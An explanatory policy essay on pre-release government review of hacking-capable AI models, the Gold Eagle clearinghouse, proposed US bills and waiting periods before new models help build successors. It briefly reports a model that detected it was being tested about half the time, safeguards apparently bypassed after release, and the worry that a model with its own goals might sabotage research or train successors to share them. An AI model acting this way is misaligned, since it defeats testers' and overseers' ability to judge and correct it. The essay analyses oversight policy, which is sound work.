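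At least one model has been through a review since then. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted Astra for review and found the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Other developers have probably taken part. But neither developers nor the government has to publish the results or say who participated, so outsiders can't tell whether a review has ever found a problem or delayed a release.

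Some of the secrecy is justified, because publishing a hacking test would help developers train their models to pass it and might give attackers ideas. But when the results are classified, defenders such as the people who run a hospital's computers don't get the warning they need to respond.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests a compromise modeled on encryption export controls. For decades, the government told companies what key length would bring a product under the rules but kept its assessment methods secret. It could similarly publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review of an AI model, and yearly figures on the number of models reviewed and the length and outcomes of the reviews, without revealing much to attackers.

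### What fits into 30 days

A month is long enough to measure a model's hacking ability, but showing that its safeguards will hold is harder. Testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours, yet three days after its release the government thought somebody had found a way around them.

A month is also long enough to warn people. Many useful precautions, such as checking that backups work, don't depend on knowing about a particular flaw. The order directs CISA to help agencies and critical infrastructure operators get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which Project Glasswing had mostly left out.

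Most repairs don't fit within a 30-day government review. Suppose officials start scanning important software on the first day and have confirmed a serious flaw by day 7. If the maintainer takes two weeks to fix it, which is Anthropic's optimistic average, the patch arrives on day 21 and users have nine days to install it before the review ends. Software companies take much longer to fix a flaw, 63 days on average. The stage for trusted partners could provide the missing time. With Mythos, 63 days passed between the first partners' access and the release of Fable 5. Adding 30 days for the government would make about three months, which is much closer to the time a repair takes.

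### Gold Eagle

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House (2026) announced it in July as Gold Eagle and promised patches "at a speed and scale never seen before". The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage the clearinghouse with AI developers and infrastructure companies that choose to take part.

Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws, checks whether they are real, removes duplicates and decides which to fix first. It then passes them to software makers through VINCE, an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It can't order anyone to fix a flaw. At the launch, officials hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect the reports, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*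 (2026). The lack of detail about protection is serious because a central list of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief.

Removing duplicate reports would help software maintainers. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that its private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and was getting roughly 70 by August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. If ten researchers report the same flaw and the clearinghouse sends the maintainer a single checked report, the maintainer has nine fewer to read, though the patch still takes as long to write.

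In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown, but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. According to Inside Privacy, the White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and ranking flaws. It doesn't appear to have published a count of the flaws that software makers have since fixed. This autumn, maintainers took no less time to patch the flaws that Anthropic reported than they had before the end of August. This is discouraging, but it is only weak evidence about the programme, because many of those reports may never have gone through Gold Eagle.

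### Release at the deadline or only with approval

The executive order leaves open what happens if the government hasn't decided in time, which any law on pre-release review would have to settle.

| Design | What the company has to do | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| US merger control | Report the merger and wait, usually 30 days | The merger can go ahead |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing, though it may offer up to 30 days of access | The release can go ahead |
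| EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission | The release can go ahead |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | The model presumably stays unreleased |

*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which makes it a licence under the definition used for speed bumps.

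Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the July version, which relied on published risk plans, incident reports and independent auditors. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, who could warn officials well before a model was ready. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and open-weight models could match today's most advanced models long before then.

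According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff argues that voluntary safeguards don't last because a company that takes more care than its competitors falls behind. This supports a compulsory wait, since delaying every developer equally removes most of that disadvantage, but it doesn't show that release should require approval.

Release by default and required approval have different effects when evaluators have a backlog. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Suppose a single team of evaluators had received all three models that day and tested them one at a time, taking two weeks for each. It would have finished on days 14, 28 and 42. With release by default after 30 days, the third model would have come out after only two days of testing. Required approval would have delayed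 it for another 12 days, even if it was harmless.

When officials can block a release just by withholding approval, delay does them little harm, but they could lose their jobs if they approve a model that later causes a disaster. De Mooy therefore wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model by default. This would give officials a reason to examine the most worrying model first. Officials who wanted more time or a restriction would have to give written reasons and name the law that allowed it, and the developer could appeal.

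The choice between allowing release by default and requiring approval first depends on whether anyone can undo the release. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, so a mistaken release of a hosted model can be short-lived, though an attacker may do harm before anyone notices. Nobody can recall an open-weight model. Allowing release by default therefore seems reasonable for most hosted models, while requiring approval is easier to defend for a highly capable open-weight model.

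### Notification without a wait in the EU

The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about general-purpose models with systemic risk, but they don't have to wait for a response before release. Under Article 52, a developer must give notice within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets it if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can usually predict this figure, so the notice may arrive months before the release. The developer must also test the model and reduce its risks. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

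The EU's early notice gives officials more time than a 30-day review does, without delaying the release. But officials can learn little from it about how dangerous the model is. De Mooy points out that training can become more efficient, and that inexpensive adjustments after training can give a model new abilities without pushing it over the threshold. A test like the NSA's measures those abilities directly, but it can't be run until the model exists. The two approaches would work well together, because evaluators could use the notice to plan when to expect a model and what staff to have ready.

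### Who tests the models and who gets them early

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which cites Politico. An official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

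Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the most experienced testers of hacking ability, although adding testers does create more chances for someone to steal or leak a model. If the British and American governments each needed two weeks, testing one after the other would take four weeks and testing at the same time would take two. British hospitals would also get their warning later if Britain tested second, even though they use much of the same software as American hospitals.

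Giving the NSA a leading role also creates a conflict of interest. The agency has some of the government's best hackers, but it gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign networks, so it has a reason to want some software flaws left open. The order requires protections for developers' secrets and against untrustworthy insiders, but it does not require officials to disclose every flaw they find by using a developer's model.

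Early access is commercially valuable, which makes favouritism a risk. A bank with early access can repair its systems before its competitors, and a security company can build products that others can't. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with access under the government's informal process and found no published criteria for choosing them. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Altman said extensive testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". But a developer choosing alone might favour its best customers. Published criteria and a right to appeal would limit both problems.

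### Models the review doesn't reach

No American review could have delayed GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview at building exploits in August. The framework may not cover American open-weight models either. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing Axios, says they are exempt, though the framework's secrecy makes this hard to check. An exemption would leave out the models that cannot be withdrawn once released.

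The existence of foreign models is a weaker objection to a short review than to a long one. Open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind leading models in hacking, so a 30-day review of a leading model would normally end well before an open equivalent appeared. If the review took six months, attackers might already have an equivalent by the time it ended. Waiting also does little good when a model only matches what is already available, so evaluators could save time by clearing such models quickly.

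The Blaze also warns that the wait gives China time to overtake the United States. If developers keep working during the review, a 30-day wait for every model makes each release a month later, but the delays don't accumulate. However, The Blaze reports that the framework restricts employees' use of a new model during the 30 days. If so, the review also slows the research that developers would have done with the model.

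## Waiting before new AI models help build the next ones

A government review or a restricted release like that of Mythos limits who outside a company can use a new model. From the day the model is ready, the company's own researchers may still use it to build the next one. The defenders here are the people who test, secure and oversee AI systems, and they may still be studying one model when the next arrives. Delaying the public release doesn't give them more time if research inside the company keeps speeding up.

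AI already does much of this work. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They reported on 5 November 2026 that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so almost nobody outside the company can check the estimate. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI is speeding up its research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

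### What Anthropic has done and what Amodei proposes

Using AI models to improve the next generation of models is called recursive self-improvement. It ranges from models writing code that filters data, which companies have relied on for years, to models building their own successors without human involvement. Amodei thinks AI can't yet build its successors alone but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try this. In September, he called for slower growth in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

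*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines five principles for US legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement. A company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Researchers could keep using older models in the meantime.

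That is a proposal. The other rows in the table are steps that Anthropic has taken or committed itself to.

| Measure | Status | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Proposed for all frontier developers | Studying the model and keeping automated research under control |
| 14 days before a new frontier model helps improve later ones | Adopted by Anthropic as an experiment | Keeping a new model from starting on its successor at once |
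| At least six weeks' delay to the next model's pretraining, from November to January | Under way | Protecting the model from theft and improving its alignment |
| Pause on general release of new frontier models | Under way, with no fixed end | Improving the filters that detect misuse |

Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge dataset. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes him as saying that the misuse filters were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

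The 14-day rule exempts safety and security work. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the wait is 14 days rather than the recommended 60 to 90 because of pressure from competitors and investors. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time.

Anthropic has given the defenders more staff during the pretraining delay. Dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are making the same move, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic is the only source for that count, which doesn't show how serious the issues were.

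It is harder to say what testers could do in 14 days. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic would fit within a 90-day wait, but METR was studying the company's whole research effort, not testing one model. Some problems also take time to appear, such as those that arise when many copies of a model work together or when a model keeps memories over a long task.

A wait can also end before testers can determine whether a model is safe. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) recounts how OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Testers found that about half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether it was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. The agency's power to extend the wait is therefore an important part of Amodei's proposal.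 No outside body has that power in Anthropic's 14-day trial.

### Using only models that are nine months old

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, had suggested a much longer wait in August. Its *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research.

One of its reasons is that a model with goals of its own might sabotage research or train its successor to share those goals. A nine-month lag delays the chance for a model capable of this to do it, and gives testers time to look for warning signs. The public would also probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, so society would have some experience of the model's abilities before those abilities sped up research.

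The Project calls its ideas tentative and considers a lag an imperfect substitute for limiting risk directly. It would prefer a legal limit on the danger of each company's work, as estimated by outside assessors. This would reward companies for choosing safer designs, whereas a fixed lag applies equally to safe and dangerous models. But estimates of danger are much easier to dispute than a model's age. Assessors would also need preparation and good judgement, and companies would press them for favourable estimates.

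### An illustration with six models

How much a wait slows a company down depends on how much better the new model is at research than the one it replaces. Suppose researchers using Model 1 need 180 days to build Model 2. Every later model takes the same amount of work, but each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. The researchers can use Model 1 from day 0 under every rule, and during a wait they keep using the best model allowed. These numbers are invented, and nine months counts as 270 days.

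| Finishes training | No wait | 14 days | 90 days | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | Day 180 | Day 180 | Day 180 | Day 180 |
| Model 3 | Day 300 | Day 305 | Day 330 | Day 360 |
| Model 4 | Day 380 | Day 389 | Day 440 | Day 510 |
| Model 5 | Day 433 | Day 447 | Day 520 | Day 630 |
| Model 6 | Day 469 | Day 488 | Day 577 | Day 710 |

With a 14-day wait, the researchers keep using Model 1 until day 194 and complete 14 of the 180 days' worth of work. They then finish the rest in 111 days with Model 2. Model 3 arrives less than five days late because the researchers lose only the extra speed Model 2 would have given them during the wait.

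If each model multiplies the speed of research by *g*, a wait of *w* days costs

*w* × (1 − 1/*g*)

days per generation, provided it ends before the next model is ready. With *g* at 1.5, the cost is a third of the wait. If each model sped up research by only 10%, a 14-day wait would cost little more than a day. The rule therefore slows companies most when AI is speeding up research most, and the AI Futures Project hopes this will make it acceptable to people who doubt that self-improvement will be fast.

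When the wait is long, the company can finish a new model before the wait on the previous one ends. Under the nine-month rule, it finishes Model 3 on day 360 while Model 2 is still off limits, so its researchers are working two generations behind. Compared with no wait, the nine-month rule delays Model 6 by 241 days, the 90-day rule by 108 days, and the 14-day rule by 19 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants companies to stop altogether, assumes for the sake of argument that self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would delay that by 84 days, but only if all research stopped during each wait.

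### Why six weeks become two or three days

The AI Futures Project has also estimated the effect of Amodei's measures with its computer model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these medians:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
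| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months until the same two milestones |

The last row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The medians come from wide distributions, so the real effects could be much larger or smaller.

The six-week delay loses so little time because Anthropic has postponed one stage of the work while its other research continues. Researchers can still test ideas on small models and use existing models to help improve their training methods. When pretraining starts in January, it can use what they have learned by then, so the delayed model should be better than one begun in November would have been. The estimate implies that this makes up for about 95% of the lost time. The pretraining delay also happens only once, whereas a 14-day wait recurs with each new model and slows the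 research that leads to the next.

Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research has continued but thinks it will make up for only some of the delay. Lifland also suspects that the model slightly underestimates the effect. If the calculation assumes that research continues at its usual strength, it leaves out the engineers who have moved from capabilities to security. Even so, the effect would have to be many times larger than estimated to come close to six weeks.

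The estimate of two or three days covers only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to make the next model harder to steal and better aligned, and stronger security would help even if the model's abilities arrived on the original date. The estimate is a better guide to the waits on research use, which are mainly meant to slow things down.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. This is not independent confirmation, but it can be compared with Amodei's own goal. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to advance alignment. A 60-day wait would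 provide about a third of a year.

### The employees' letter and the charge of regulatory capture

The call for a slowdown began with employees of the AI companies. On 28 July 2026 they published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", saying that society may need "the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, in case that became necessary, but didn't ask for any particular wait.

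More than 1,300 employees from every US frontier AI company signed, according to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support. Fist and Khan find good evidence that companies are moving quickly towards automating AI research. They are less sure how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be, so they recommend preparing for a slowdown without committing to one.

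David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reports. The term means that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, usually to keep out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued at more length that regulating frontier companies, which can afford large legal teams, lets them write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also objected that Amodei had written at length about keeping AI under control without discussing how to control the officials who could switch it off.

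The charge is weaker against the waiting period than against the rest of the plan. A new company that builds on existing models would not have to wait, and the rule would delay the leading developers most because they train the models that advance the frontier. The charge is stronger against mandatory audits and licensed testers, since a large company can absorb their cost more easily than a small one. Much would also depend on who defined "significantly greater capabilities".

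To address the worry about officials, Amodei proposes the transparent process that Anthropic already wants for blocking releases. The AI Futures Project argues that simple numerical limits are also harder to abuse than judgements about risk, because they apply to every company equally. In September, commentators on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* had discussed whether product liability could be used instead. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but doesn't think liability is enough by itself. A lawsuit would be of little use after a company had lost control of its AI.

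### Rivals and China

A rival that doesn't wait is a substitute, just as a copied model is. One company's delay doesn't directly affect releases like the four Gemini 4 models Google put out between mid-October and 18 November. Senator Schiff's point that a careful company falls behind its competitors applies here too. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI has stated in its safety rules since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

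Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will put pressure on other AI companies. He says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. This may work for a practice that is easy to adopt, but he also says that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. Companies can't simply agree among themselves either, because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support, as Amodei says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI's leaders published their own statement the same day as his November essay, but it proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

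Neither the US nor the Chinese government, the two that matter most, welcomed the September call. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Whether a slowdown would give China the lead depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. They train their models on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, so an American slowdown would leave them less to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if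 American progress stopped completely.

By these estimates, a 60- to 90-day wait would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. A nine-month lag is riskier because its effects could grow larger than the present gap within a few model generations. If a company also sells a model to the public before its own researchers may use it, a Chinese developer could do its research with a newer American model than the Americans could, unless the company blocked such use.

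The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. It also says that American companies can't yet protect their models from a foreign government, so racing ahead might give China the same capabilities shortly afterwards. A slowdown that companies used to improve security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead. This argument holds only if security does improve, so it matters how Anthropic uses its six weeks.

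The Project and Amodei disagree most about a general pause. Amodei opposes one because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland and his colleagues think learning to align superintelligence will take many years, far longer than the American lead. They would stop AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. They would resume research only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as they could.

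### Checking that a company has waited

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when its researchers begin to use it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when it begins. The best outside evidence is Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October, in which the company told investors that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that there was some change to the schedule.

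*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a way to check how long a company has waited before using a new model. Whenever the company saved a version of a model that it might want to use, it would send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the model's parameters. The hash doesn't reveal the parameters, but changing any of them would change the hash. Staff could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90. Sending the hash late would only make the company wait longer.

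The proposal also tries to stop companies from avoiding the wait by improving a model in many small steps. It compares each version with the last model that completed its wait, not with the previous version. If the threshold were 10 points on some test and each update added 4, the third update would trigger a wait.

A hash identifies the waiting model but can't show whether someone is using it early, so auditors also need records of what the company's models have been doing. Six METR staff are getting "employee-like" access at Anthropic, but Mother Jones notes that such access still depends on company policy. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators all the access that "employee-like" promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Interviewing employees and protecting whistleblowers would help. The AI Futures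 Project also suggests software that proves which programs a computer has run.

The exemption for safety research is the hardest part to police, because the same work often makes a model both safer and more capable. Anthropic decides for itself which of its work counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. It also suggests requiring companies to publish their exempt safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that passed off capabilities research as safety work would then pay for the research and share the results with its competitors.

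Defenders may sometimes need a new model before its waiting period ends. For example, if an older model were already causing damage, a newly trained one might be the best tool for stopping it. Under annawang's proposal, the auditor could release one named version early for that incident only, and the body that sets the rules would then confirm or revoke the decision.
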